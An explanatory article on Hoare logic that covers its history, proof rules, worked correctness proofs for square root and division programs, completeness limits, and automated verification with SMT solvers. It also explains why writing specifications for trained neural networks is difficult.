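# Hoare logic: proving program postconditions, and why the method is hard to apply to neural networks

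## Programs, specifications and trained networks

Hoare logic is a set of rules for proving, by reasoning alone, that a computer program gives the result it should. The British computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced it in 1969 in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which showed how to start from a condition that holds before a program runs and derive another that must hold when it ends. Programmers have since applied the method and its descendants to compilers, operating systems and other software in which faults are expensive. Researchers have had much less success applying it to neural networks, the programs behind present-day AI. The logic works on a neural network as it does on any other program, but often nobody can write down the condition to prove, and where somebody can, the computation needed to check it becomes very large as the network grows.

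### A small program and its specification

The integer square root of a number n is the largest whole number whose square does not exceed n. For 10 it is 3, since 3 × 3 = 9 and 4 × 4 = 16. A slow but simple way to find it is to count upwards from zero:

```
r := 0
while (r + 1) * (r + 1) <= n do
    r := r + 1
```

The sign `:=` means "store the value on the right in the variable on the left". With n = 10, the program sets r to 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn and then stops, because 4 × 4 is more than 10. The program's *state* at any moment is the values of all its variables. Here the state is n = 10 and r = 0 when the loop begins, and n = 10 and r = 3 when it ends. An *assertion* is a logical statement that is true or false of a given state. For example, "r × r ≤ n" is true of both those states, while "r = 3" is true only of the second.

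Two assertions pin down what the function is for. The *precondition* is what the function may assume when it starts, in this case n ≥ 0. The *postcondition* is what must be true when it has finished:

r ≥ 0 and r × r ≤ n < (r + 1) × (r + 1)

That line doesn't mention counting or loops. A cleverer program that found the answer by repeatedly halving an interval would have to meet the same postcondition, and someone who only wants to use the function can ignore the code. The precondition also determines whether an error lies in the call or in the function. No value of r satisfies the postcondition for n = −4, so a programmer who calls the function with −4 has made the mistake.

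Even two lines like these take some care. The program `n := 0; r := 0` satisfies the postcondition for every input, because 0 ≤ 0 < 1, but it overwrites the number it was supposed to work on. To rule it out, one has to add the requirement that n keeps its initial value. Computers can also store only a limited range of integers, and Hoare listed three things that can happen when a result is too big: the program never completes, the machine substitutes the largest number it can hold, or the count wraps round to the bottom of the range. A *specification* is the full statement of what one sets out to prove. It includes the preconditions, the postconditions and assumptions about the program's surroundings, such as how the machine handles results that are too big.

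The assumption matters for the counting program. Suppose that n is a standard signed 64-bit integer, with a maximum value of 2^63 − 1, and that anything larger wraps round into the negative numbers. When r reaches 3,037,000,499, the next square is too big to store and comes out negative. That negative number is smaller than n, so the test passes and the loop runs on past the right answer. This happens for about the 5.9 billion largest values of n.

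### Testing and proof

A fault with 5.9 billion chances to show itself ought to be easy to find. But there are 2^63 non-negative values of n, and a randomly chosen one triggers the fault about once in 1.6 billion tries. A programmer who runs the function on 0, 1, 10, 99, 100 and a few thousand random numbers will see the right answer every time. (An experienced tester would also try the largest possible input, and would catch this particular fault. Not every fault sits at the edge.)

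According to Hoare, programmers in 1969 normally tried a program on particular cases, changed it when the results were wrong, and came to believe it would always work after a reasonable variety of successes. He estimated that this often took more than half of a project's time. Stanford's course project page *Hoare Logic* quotes the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on the weakness of this practice: "Testing can show the presence of errors, but not their absence".

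Testing a program on every possible input is impractical. Hoare's example was a routine that divides x by y and returns the quotient and the remainder. If x and y are 64-bit integers, there are 2^128 possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that ran a billion tests a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all, far longer than the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10^10 years.

A proof leaves n as a symbol and reasons about the code, so it can cover every input at once. The counting loop can stop only when its test is false, and if the arithmetic is exact, a false test means that (r + 1) × (r + 1) is greater than n. This proves the right-hand half of the postcondition for every n. The left-hand half needs an argument about what stays true on each pass through the loop, and Hoare's proof rules give the form of that argument. Under wrap-round arithmetic, the argument fails at the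 loop's test, because a wrapped square below n no longer implies a real square below n. Attempting the proof therefore exposes the fault that thousands of random tests would miss. Hoare counted this among the practical benefits of proving programs. If a program has a hidden dependence on some peculiarity of one machine, an attempted proof that does not assume that peculiarity will fail, and the programmer learns of the dependence in advance.

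### From Turing to Hoare

The idea is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. Alan Turing presented a paper called "Checking a large routine" on 24 June 1949 at the conference that inaugurated the EDSAC, an early computer at Cambridge, according to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*. He asked how one can check a routine "in the sense of making sure that it is right", and began his answer with school arithmetic. Leroy (2021) reproduces the passage in *How can we reason about software?* Turing wrote out five four-digit numbers and their sum, 26104. Someone who has only the sum must check the whole addition at once, because digits carry from column to column. If the column totals are also given (23, 29, 17 and 34, from left to right), the checker can check each column separately and then do one small addition.

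Turing wanted programmers to supply assertions about the states that the machine can reach while running their routines. His example routine computed the factorial of n, that is 1 × 2 × … × n, on a machine that could add but not multiply. He tabulated the contents of five storage lines at seven marked points in the routine, and the checker could verify each column of the table independently of the others. He also asked the programmer for a quantity that keeps falling as the routine runs, as evidence that the routine eventually stops.

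Turing remarked in the talk that his claim held only if the factorial was less than 2^40, the capacity of a storage line, and added that he had ignored this condition. The factorial of 15 is already too large. One of the earliest program proofs on record therefore depended on an assumption about the machine that the proof left out.

The printed version of the paper contained several transcription errors, and a corrected text appeared only in 1984. The American computer scientist Robert Floyd took the next step eighteen years after the talk, in *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), which Leroy treats as a rediscovery. Floyd worked with flowcharts, diagrams in which boxes stand for commands and arrows show the order in which the machine carries them out. He attached an assertion to each arrow and required of each box that if the assertion on the way in is true when the machine reaches the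 box, the assertion on the way out is true when it leaves. Checking each box once is enough to prove, by induction on the number of commands executed, that any run that starts from a true assertion and finishes will end at a true one. His first illustration was a program that adds up n numbers, with an assertion at the exit that the variable S holds their sum.

Floyd claimed no originality for this proof method and credited Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur had also published a similar method in 1966, using "snapshots" of the state to verify a program that finds the largest number in a list. In *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, Apt and Olderog (2019) point out that Naur had no proof rules behind the snapshots, and they regard Floyd's method as the first fully formal one.

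Hoare acknowledged that his treatment was essentially Floyd's, applied to program text instead of flowcharts. Apt and Olderog think this change made the difference, because the structure of the text can guide the structure of the proof, and because some programs, such as those with procedures that call themselves, do not fit easily into a flowchart. Hoare opens the 1969 paper by claiming that everything about a program's behaviour in a given environment can in principle be found out from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning". In practice this is laborious. The division routine fits on two lines, but its formal proof takes twelve, and Hoare himself called the proof excessively tedious. He still thought that proof would be worthwhile in the end, because errors could have consequences such as lost spacecraft and crashed aeroplanes.

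Hoare also wrote that one can prove a program does what its user wants if the user's intentions can be expressed as rigorous assertions about the values of variables. This condition was easy to meet for the programs in these early papers, because mathematicians had long since defined factorials and quotients. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* redoes Turing's example with Why3, a modern verification tool, and needs only a few symbols to state that n is at least 0 on entry and that the result equals the factorial of n on exit.

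### Neural networks

A program that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs receives the brightness values of a few hundred thousand pixels and returns "cat" or "dog". The precondition is that every brightness lies between 0 and 255 and that the picture shows one animal or the other. Only the first of these conditions is an assertion about numbers. The postcondition, that the answer is "cat" exactly when the picture shows a cat, has the same problem. To make it an assertion about numbers, somebody would have to define, in terms of pixel values, what it is for a picture to show a cat. Nobody has managed this, so engineers instead collect a large number of photographs that people have already labelled and fit a neural network to them.

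A neural network is a long calculation in layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a *weight*, and adds up the products and a constant. In many networks, the unit then applies the function ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), max(0, z), which changes a negative sum to 0 and leaves a positive sum as it is. Such a layer turns a list of numbers x into ReLU(Wx + b), where W is the table of weights and b is the list of constants. Without ReLU, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums, which can separate answers only with straight boundaries. The last layer usually omits ReLU and produces one score for each possible answer, and the network's output is the answer with the highest score.

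It is possible to build a very small network by hand. This one computes the larger of two numbers a and b, with three units in its first layer:

output = ReLU(b − a) + ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a)

For a = 2 and b = 5, the network outputs 3 + 2 − 0 = 5. Since ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) always equals a, the output is a + ReLU(b − a), which is b if b is larger and a otherwise. This proves that the network outputs the larger number for every pair, again assuming exact arithmetic. Weighted sums and ReLUs therefore don't in themselves prevent a proof. This network was easy to prove correct because "the larger of two numbers" has a definition to prove it against.

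A practical neural network has far too many weights to choose by hand. Even a modest network for reading handwritten digits has 79,510 weights and constants if it takes 28 × 28 pixel pictures and has a single layer of 100 units and ten outputs. *Training* finds their values. The weights start out random. A training program runs the network on some of the examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. It then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the loss, moves every weight a small step in the better direction, and repeats the process with more examples. After thousands or millions of steps, the network gets most of the examples right and, if training has gone well, most new pictures of the same kind. Engineers check its performance on new pictures by holding back some labelled ones from training,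 which is the kind of testing that Hoare and Dijkstra considered inadequate.

With the square root, the rule existed first, and a programmer wrote the code to meet it. If the two disagree, one can find out where. Training fits a network's weights to examples because nobody could state the rule, so the network's answer for a photograph outside the collection can only be checked against a person's opinion. Hoare's claim about program text still holds. The text of the digit reader is a few lines of arithmetic and 79,510 numbers, and one can deduce from it exactly what the network outputs for a given picture, but not whether that output is right.

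Engineers sometimes train a network to imitate a function they could compute exactly, because the network is faster or uses less memory. In these cases, the exact function can serve as the specification for proofs about the network.

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, differ greatly from those exceptions. A language model is a network of the same general kind with billions of weights or more, though its layers also include an operation called attention, which combines information from different places in a text, and designers often prefer a smoother curve to ReLU. The network takes a text, split into pieces that are words or parts of words, and outputs the probability that each piece in a fixed vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". A little ordinary code then picks a piece according to the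 probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this many times to produce a whole answer. Because the code usually picks at random, the same question can get different answers.

In the first and longest part of training, the examples are existing text, so each prediction can be compared with the piece that actually comes next. Developers then adjust the weights further, partly using tasks whose results a program can check, such as sums or code that must pass its tests, and partly using people's ratings of whole answers. For a request like "summarise this contract fairly", developers have only examples and ratings to work with.

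## The Hoare triple and its rules of proof

A *Hoare triple* is a claim of the form {P} C {Q}, where P and Q are assertions and C is a command or a whole program. The claim is true if every run of C that starts in a state satisfying P either never ends or ends in a state satisfying Q. Hoare himself put the braces around the program. Later writers moved them to the assertions, because one can then insert further assertions anywhere in the program text, as Apt and Olderog explain. In this notation, the claim about the counting program is:

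{n ≥ 0} r := 0; while (r + 1) × (r + 1) ≤ n do r := r + 1 {r ≥ 0 and r × r ≤ n < (r + 1) × (r + 1)}

A triple covers all the starting states that P allows, so one run that violates the postcondition is enough to refute it. The triple {x ≥ 0} x := x − 1 {x ≥ 0} is false because the command turns 0 into −1, although the postcondition holds for every other allowed starting value.

The postcondition Q describes only the final state, which makes it awkward to express requirements such as "n keeps its initial value", which the square root specification needed. *Methods and Logics for Proving Programs* (Cousot, 1990) gives the usual remedy, an extra variable that occurs only in the assertions. With n = N in both the precondition and the postcondition, N records the starting value, and the program cannot change N because N does not occur in it. The triple still allows the program to overwrite n and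 restore it before the end, which is harmless unless another program reads n in the meantime.

### The rules

Hoare's 1969 system had an axiom for assignment and rules for sequences, loops and logical consequence. A rule for conditionals came soon afterwards. Apart from the consequence rule, the axiom and rules each match one program construct, so the program's structure determines which one to apply.

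**Assignment.** Write P[x := t] for the assertion P with the expression t in place of every x. Then the following triple is always true:

{P[x := t]} x := t {P}

To find the condition that must hold before an assignment, one takes the condition that should hold after it and replaces the variable with the expression assigned to it. For example, r ≥ 0 holds after r := r − y exactly when r − y ≥ 0 holds before, because the new value of r is the old value of r − y.

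The substitution goes backwards, from postcondition to precondition, though most people expect it to go forwards. Forward substitution applied to x := 1 with the precondition x = 0 would give {x = 0} x := 1 {1 = 0}, whose postcondition is false. Keeping the precondition and adding the equation x = t also fails. With x := x + 1 and the precondition x = 5, it gives a postcondition that includes the impossible equation x = x + 1. Both versions fail because they don't distinguish the old value of x from the new one. A correct forward rule, which Apt and Olderog extract from Floyd's paper, needs an extra variable for the old value, whereas Hoare's backward rule does not. For x := x + 1 with the precondition x = 5, the forward rule gives the postcondition that there is some number y such that y = 5 and x = y + 1.

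The axiom requires that evaluating t does not change any variable and that different names refer to different places in memory. If x and y are two names for the same place, then {y = 3} x := 2 {y = 3} fits the axiom's pattern but is false. Pointers, which are variables that hold the address of other data, easily create this situation, and Hoare listed them among the features that "present real difficulty".

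Under the sequence rule, if {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} are true, then {P} C₁; C₂ {Q} is also true. R must be both the postcondition of C₁ and the precondition of C₂, and the assignment axiom usually supplies it. Suppose x should be 8 after x := x + 1; x := 2 × x. Before the second command, 2 × x = 8 must hold, so x = 4. Before the first, x + 1 = 4 must hold, so x = 3.

By the **conditional rule**, if {P and B} C₁ {Q} and {P and not B} C₂ {Q} are true, so is {P} if B then C₁ else C₂ {Q}. Both branches must establish the same postcondition, and the proof of each can use the result of the test. For example, ReLU can be written as the program "if z < 0 then y := 0 else y := z", and the postcondition "y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z" holds for every z. In the first branch, substituting 0 for y in the postcondition gives 0 ≥ 0 and 0 ≥ z, which follows from z < 0. In the second, substituting z for y gives z ≥ 0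 and z ≥ z, which follows because z < 0 is false.

**Consequence.** If P implies P′, {P′} C {Q′} is true, and Q′ implies Q, then {P} C {Q} is true. The rule lets us strengthen a precondition or weaken a postcondition. The ReLU example already used it to get from z < 0 to "0 ≥ 0 and 0 ≥ z". This is the only rule that brings ordinary mathematics into a program proof. Even {true} x := 0 {x ≠ 1} depends on it, because the assignment axiom gives the precondition 0 ≠ 1, and we still have to show that true implies 0 ≠ 1.

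**Loop.** If {P and B} C {P} is true, so is

{P} while B do C {P and not B}

An assertion P is a *loop invariant* if it is true before the loop starts and each pass leaves it true. By induction, P is then true after any number of passes, including none. When the loop stops, its test B is false, so the postcondition is P ∧ ¬B. The invariant may be false partway through a pass.

### Division by repeated subtraction

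Hoare's example finds the quotient q and the remainder r of x divided by y by subtracting y until less than y is left:

```
r := x;
q := 0;
while y <= r do
    r := r - y;
    q := q + 1
```

The precondition is x ≥ 0 and y > 0. The postcondition is x = q × y + r and 0 ≤ r and y > r. For x = 17 and y = 5, the state at the loop's test goes through these values:

| Passes completed | r | q | q × y + r |
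|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 + 17 = 17 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 5 + 12 = 17 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 10 + 7 = 17 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 15 + 2 = 17 |

The last column never changes, which suggests the invariant x = q × y + r and r ≥ 0, abbreviated Inv. Inv is also the postcondition without y > r, which holds when the loop's test fails. In the middle of the first pass, r is already 12 while q is still 0, so Inv is false until the second assignment makes it true again.

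The whole proof takes ten lines.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x ≥ 0 and y > 0 implies x = 0 × y + x and x ≥ 0 | arithmetic |
| 2 | {x = 0 × y + x and x ≥ 0} r := x {x = 0 × y + r and r ≥ 0} | assignment |
| 3 | {x = 0 × y + r and r ≥ 0} q := 0 {Inv} | assignment |
| 4 | {x ≥ 0 and y > 0} r := x; q := 0 {Inv} | sequence and consequence, 1–3 |
| 5 | Inv and y ≤ r implies x = (q + 1) × y + (r − y) and r − y ≥ 0 | arithmetic |
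| 6 | {x = (q + 1) × y + (r − y) and r − y ≥ 0} r := r − y {x = (q + 1) × y + r and r ≥ 0} | assignment |
| 7 | {x = (q + 1) × y + r and r ≥ 0} q := q + 1 {Inv} | assignment |
| 8 | {Inv and y ≤ r} r := r − y; q := q + 1 {Inv} | sequence and consequence, 5–7 |
| 9 | {Inv} while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := q + 1) {Inv and y > r} | loop, 8 |
| 10 | {x ≥ 0 and y > 0} the whole program {x = q × y + r and 0 ≤ r and y > r} | sequence, 4 and 9 |

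Someone reconstructing the proof would start from Inv on line 3 and work upwards, then do the same from line 7. Only lines 1 and 5 contain mathematics. In line 5, (q + 1) × y + (r − y) simplifies to q × y + r, which equals x by Inv, and y ≤ r gives r − y ≥ 0. The other lines require only pattern matching, which a machine can do.

Hoare's own version omits the clause r ≥ 0 because all his variables range over the non-negative integers. Apt's *Ten Years of Hoare's Logic* (1981) allows negative integers too, so the invariant needs the clause. Without it, the loop rule would prove only that x = q × y + r and y > r, and x = 17, y = 5, q = 4, r = −3 would satisfy both conditions. An invariant of r ≥ 0 alone is also too weak, because the proved result would not relate q and r to x. An assertion can be too strong to be an invariant as well. For example, q = 0 is true when the loop starts but false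 after the first pass.

Guessing the invariant takes insight, and Apt remarks that the rest of the proof is then straightforward. He also shows how an invariant can lead to a better program. To compute x to the power y, one can set a := x, b := y and z := 1, and then repeat "b := b − 1; z := z × a" until b is 0. The invariant is z × aᵇ = xʸ. Halving b and squaring a when b is even also preserves the invariant, so one can add those steps without changing the argument that the final z equals xʸ. For y = 1000, this reduces the number of multiplications from 1000 to 15.

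### Partial and total correctness

The proof of the division program never uses the condition y > 0. Line 1 mentions it, but x ≥ 0 is enough there. The same ten lines therefore prove the triple with the precondition x ≥ 0 alone, which allows y = 0. But when y = 0, no remainder can satisfy both 0 ≤ r and 0 > r, so how can the proof be right?

With x = 17 and y = 0, the program sets r to 17 and enters the loop because 0 ≤ 17. Each pass adds 1 to q and subtracts 0 from r, so r stays at 17 and the loop never ends. The triple holds vacuously, because it covers only runs that end and here there are none. In Cousot's example, the program "while true do skip", where `skip` does nothing, satisfies every postcondition, including 1 = 2.

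This kind of guarantee is called *partial correctness*, which means that if the program ends, its result is right. *Total correctness* adds that the program ends from every state satisfying the precondition. Hoare's rules prove only partial correctness, as he acknowledged. His published theorem about division has the precondition "true", so it covers division by zero, but only because the program never ends in that case. A run may also fail to finish because a number exceeds the machine's range or storage runs out. Hoare thought it better to prove the conditional claim and rely on the machine for a warning in such cases, but he did want to exclude infinite loops by proof. Cousot leaves open whether omitting termination was a regrettable oversight or a fruitful simplification.

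To prove termination, one looks for the kind of quantity that Turing had asked for in 1949, one that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. Apt and Olderog give a rule from 1976 that builds this into the treatment of loops. Besides the invariant, one picks an integer expression t and proves two more things:

- {Inv and B and t = z} C {t < z}, where z is a variable that occurs nowhere else: each pass makes t smaller.
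- Inv implies t ≥ 0: t never drops below zero.

A loop can make only finitely many passes if each pass lowers an integer t by at least 1 and t never goes below 0. For division, t is r, which falls from 17 to 12, 7 and 2 in the example. The proof must show that r < z after each pass, where z is the value of r at the start of that pass. Substituting backwards through the loop body turns this goal into r − y < z, which amounts to y > 0 because r = z at the start. The invariant must therefore include y > 0. The loop never assigns to y, so this condition stays true as long as the precondition guarantees it at the start. A proof of total correctness for y = 0 fails at this step.

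In 1979, the computer scientist David Harel published a later rule whose invariant includes the number of passes remaining. For division, "n passes remain" means n × y ≤ r < (n + 1) × y, and n takes the values 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example. Apt uses this rule in his own proof. It requires the exact number of remaining passes, which is hard to state for many loops, while the 1976 rule requires only a quantity that decreases with each pass.

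### Soundness

A proof system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. We can show that Hoare's rules are sound by checking them one at a time. The assignment axiom yields only true triples, and each rule yields a true conclusion when its premises are true. By induction on the length of the proof, the last line is therefore true, provided that the facts used in the consequence rule are true.

Trying to prove the rules sound catches mistakes in them. In *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification* (1978), the computer scientist Stephen Cook found that published rules for procedure calls usually had technical bugs. Earlier versions of his own paper had them too, and he discovered some only by trying to prove the rules sound.

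Apt points out that his division triple is true in any arithmetic where the two arithmetical facts are true, including arithmetic on a finite set of numbers from 0 up to some maximum. The division program suits such a set better than the counting program for square roots, because neither r nor q ever exceeds x when y > 0.

### Completeness

A logic is *complete* if every true statement in its language has a proof. Hoare's logic cannot be complete in this sense, and one of the two reasons Apt gives comes from arithmetic. The command x := x changes nothing, so {true} x := x {P} is true exactly when P is true in every state. A system that proved all true triples would therefore prove every truth of whole-number arithmetic, and logicians have known since Kurt Gödel's work of 1931 that no consistent system with mechanically checkable proofs can do that.

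Some true triples would have no proof even if the only assertions allowed were "true" and "false". No state satisfies "false", so {true} C {false} is true exactly when C never ends. If every such true triple had a proof, one could find out whether any given program stops by running it while generating all possible proofs one after another. Eventually, either the program would stop or a proof that it never stops would turn up. But Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves this *halting problem* for all programs.

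Cook asked whether Hoare's rules are themselves a source of incompleteness, apart from the limits on proving facts about the data. He assumed that every true assertion about the data can be used without proof, and that the assertion language is *expressive*, meaning it can describe exactly the set of possible final states for every precondition and program. Under these assumptions, every true partial-correctness triple about a program with loops and conditionals has a proof. This result is called *relative completeness*. Harel later proved a counterpart for total correctness.

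The hard part of proving Cook's theorem is showing that a suitable invariant exists for a loop. The American computer scientist Edmund Clarke simplified this step by taking as the invariant the assertion "if the loop runs from here and ends, it ends in a state satisfying Q". If this is true and the loop's test succeeds, it is still true after one more pass, because the remaining passes belong to the same run. If the test fails, the loop ends immediately, so Q must already hold. For division with y > 0, this invariant is equivalent to x = q × y + r and r ≥ 0.

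Whole-number arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is too weak a language for Hoare's logic, even though an algorithm can decide every statement in it and the oracle would therefore be an ordinary program. A loop can multiply by adding repeatedly, so programs over these numbers are as powerful as any, and Apt shows that no system of rules can then be relatively complete. With both addition and multiplication, the language is expressive, because a single number can encode a whole sequence of states. This is of limited practical help, because the invariant from the general construction is a coded description of all possible runs of the loop, and somebody still has to prove the implications that involve it.

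### Languages without a complete system

Hoare's first system did not cover procedures, which are named pieces of code that a program can call from different places. He added them in 1971, including recursive procedures, which call themselves. To prove a triple for a recursive procedure, one proves it for the procedure's body while assuming that it already holds for the calls inside. This assumption is sound for partial correctness because a call that ends contains only a finite depth of further calls, so the argument is an induction on that depth. The rule is too weak by itself. Apt shows that it cannot prove that x ends with its initial value in a recursive factorial procedure that lowers x by 1, calls itself and raises x again. Several additional rules remove this limitation.

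For some languages no set of additional rules is enough. Clarke (1977), in *Programming Language Constructs for Which It Is Impossible to Obtain Good Hoare-like Axiom Systems*, considered languages with the following five features:

- procedures that take other procedures as inputs;
- recursion;
- global variables, which procedures share with the surrounding program;
- procedures declared inside other procedures;
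- static scope, under which a name always refers to the declaration that encloses it in the program text.

Algol 60 and Pascal, two major languages of the time, had all five features. Clarke proved that no system of Hoare-style rules for such a language is both sound and complete in Cook's sense. Changing any one of the five makes a complete system possible, as long as the language also forbids two names for the same variable.

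Clarke's proof again uses the halting problem, but with variables that can hold only finitely many values. Over such data, an algorithm can decide every assertion, and the assertion language is automatically expressive, so both of Cook's assumptions hold. A program with only loops has finitely many states, so running it until it stops or repeats a state shows whether it halts. Recursion adds a stack of suspended calls that can grow without limit, but termination remains decidable because the program can normally access only the top of the stack. With all five features, a procedure passed as an argument can reach the variables of calls deeper in the stack. Clarke used this to make the stack work as a queue, and a machine with a queue can carry out any computation. The halting problem for these programs is therefore undecidable. A complete set of rules would solve it by generating proofs of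 {true} C {false}, so no such set can exist.

Completeness also fails when a language combines recursion with coroutines, which are routines that pass control back and forth, each resuming where it left off. Two recursive coroutines amount to two stacks, which are again enough for any computation. Clarke thought that allowing assertions about the stack itself would probably restore completeness, but considered this contrary to the purpose of recursion, which is to spare programmers such details. Later work recovered completeness for procedures that are passed as inputs by using a more powerful assertion language.

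Proofs in these languages are still reliable when they use sound rules, which exist and handle many programs. Clarke showed that no fixed set of such rules can handle every program, and he suggested that designers who want verifiable programs might leave these features out.

### Rice's theorem

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a broader negative result in 1953. If a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how its text is written, and some programs have the property while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

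To see why, let S be any program with its own variables, and let a new program run S and then divide x by y as above. The new program returns the right quotient and remainder if S ends, and returns nothing if S runs forever. An algorithm that could recognise every correct division program would therefore solve the halting problem. The same construction works for sorting, square roots or any other task.

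Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that takes an arbitrary program and always gives the right answer. It does not rule out proofs about individual programs, such as the ten-line proof above. Programmers rarely need the general procedure, because they usually have a reason for believing that their program works and can supply the invariant that expresses it. A tool that searches for proofs can also give up on some programs and still be right about all the others.

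Some short programs have very hard proofs. For example, a program C can try all positive whole numbers a, b and c with all exponents n greater than 2, and stop as soon as it finds aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The triple {true} C {false} is then Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

Rice's theorem also depends on programs that may run forever. A trained network of fixed size performs a fixed number of multiplications and additions for each input, and a computer can represent only finitely many inputs. Given a written postcondition that a computer can evaluate, trying every input would settle whether the network satisfies it. For the digit reader with 28 × 28 pixels and 256 levels of brightness, this would require trying about 10^1888 pictures.

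## How software tools find and check the proofs

In the hand proof of the division program, only two of the ten lines contained mathematics, and the rest were pattern matching. Verification tools automate the pattern matching. The programmer writes the code together with its preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. A generator in the tool turns this annotated program into *verification conditions*, purely logical formulas whose truth implies that the program is correct. Another program then tries to prove the formulas.

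### Weakest preconditions

Most generators use a calculation that Dijkstra published in 1975. The *weakest precondition* of a command C for a postcondition Q, written wp(C, Q), is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees that C ends and that Q holds afterwards. Any other precondition that gives the same guarantee implies it. To prove total correctness for a precondition P, it is therefore enough to prove that P implies wp(C, Q), which is a formula with no program in it. Three equations are enough to calculate wp for code without loops or procedure calls:

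- wp(x := t, Q) = Q[x := t]
- wp(C₁; C₂, Q) = wp(C₁, wp(C₂, Q))
- wp(if B then C₁ else C₂, Q) = (B implies wp(C₁, Q)) and (not B implies wp(C₂, Q))

These are Hoare's rules turned into instructions. The assertion between two commands, which his sequence rule leaves open, is now always wp(C₂, Q).

Take the program "if x < 0 then x := −x else skip; y := x + 1" and the postcondition y > 10. For y > 10 to hold at the end, x must be above 9 before the last command. Both branches of the conditional must therefore establish x > 9, which gives the conditions (x < 0 implies −x > 9) and (x ≥ 0 implies x > 9). The program meets its postcondition exactly when x starts below −9 or above 9.

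The same calculation never finishes for a loop. The division loop stops immediately with the right answer if y > r and Q holds. Substituting this condition backwards through the loop body gives the condition for stopping correctly after exactly one pass: y ≤ r, y > r − y, and Q with q + 1 and r − y in place of q and r. Another substitution covers two passes, and so on. The weakest precondition is that one of these conditions holds, but the list is endless because x can be any number of times larger than y. The generator needs an invariant instead, and because of the halting problem, no algorithm can find one for every correct loop. Some tools guess simple invariants, such as the bounds on a counter, and the programmer supplies the rest.

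### Three conditions for the division program

Given the invariant x = q × y + r and r ≥ 0, the generator no longer needs to know how many passes the loop makes. It produces three verification conditions:

- **Entry:** if x ≥ 0 and y > 0, then x = 0 × y + x and x ≥ 0.
- **Preservation:** if x = q × y + r, r ≥ 0 and y ≤ r, then x = (q + 1) × y + (r − y) and r − y ≥ 0.
- **Exit:** if x = q × y + r, r ≥ 0 and y > r, then x = q × y + r, 0 ≤ r and y > r.

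The generator uses substitution to produce the entry and preservation conditions, which are the same two lines of mathematics as in the hand proof. The three conditions together establish partial correctness. Total correctness requires a fourth condition, that each pass through the loop lowers r.

The tool passes the conditions to an *SMT solver*, a program that automatically decides whether certain logical formulas can be satisfied, that is, whether some choice of values makes them true. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", and the theories are built-in methods for numbers, arrays and other data. To prove a condition, the tool gives the solver the condition's negation, and the solver looks for values that make the assumptions true and the conclusion false. *Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) describes the possible results. "Unsat" means that no such values exist,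 so the condition is proved. "Sat" means that the solver has found a violation, and "unknown" means that it has stopped without an answer. The solver may also run out of time.

For the entry condition, the solver searches for values with x ≥ 0, y > 0 and either x ≠ 0 × y + x or x < 0. One component chooses among the alternatives and another checks the arithmetic of each choice. Since 0 × y is 0, the first alternative becomes x ≠ x, which is impossible, and the second contradicts x ≥ 0, so the solver returns "unsat". The exit condition needs no arithmetic because its conclusion repeats its assumptions, so the solver can finish even if it treats q × y as an unknown quantity.

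The preservation condition is harder to prove. The solver easily rules out r − y < 0, which contradicts y ≤ r. It must also rule out x ≠ (q + 1) × y + (r − y), which requires expanding (q + 1) × y to q × y + y.

This is simple algebra for a person, but it multiplies one variable by another. A formula is *linear* if it multiplies variables only by constants, and an algorithm can always decide whether whole numbers satisfy a linear formula. The developers of Z3, one of the most widely used solvers, class even this problem as NP-complete, so the worst cases may take time that grows exponentially with the formula's size. Dančo, Chvalovský and Janota (2026) note in *Revisiting Incremental Linearization for Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* that no algorithm can decide every case once variables multiply each other.

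A solver can get around this by replacing each product with a new unknown and solving the resulting linear formula. Suppose it replaces q × y with a and (q + 1) × y with b. Then x = 17, y = 5, q = 1, r = 12, a = 5 and b = 11 satisfy the assumptions of the preservation condition but violate its conclusion, because b + (r − y) is 11 + 7 = 18, not 17. This is a false alarm, since b should be 2 × 5 = 10. The solver that Dančo and colleagues built checks each proposed solution against real multiplication, adds a linear fact that rules out the mistake, and tries again. For example, to show that x² ≤ x is impossible when x ≥ 2, it replaces x² with p and first gets x = 2 and p = 1. It then adds the fact that p ≥ 2x whenever x ≥ 2. Together with p ≤ x, this gives 2x ≤ x, which is impossible for x ≥ 2.

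The method often works, but it is not guaranteed to finish. A good solver can fail on even a very short formula. Four leading solvers failed to find whole numbers with x³ + y³ + z³ = 79 in three minutes, while a solver by Dančo and colleagues found −19, 35 and −33 in about 20 seconds.

Verus, a verification tool for the Rust programming language, does not reason about products of variables by default. Its documentation, Verus' *Integers*, lists the law x × (a + b) = x × a + x × b among the facts that are then unavailable. A user who needs the law can cite a proved lemma from a library or ask for a separate query with the missing reasoning switched on, though the documentation describes the second option as somewhat unpredictable. Verus also has an algebra solver for equations that follow from the basic laws of addition and multiplication alone, such as the equation in the preservation condition.

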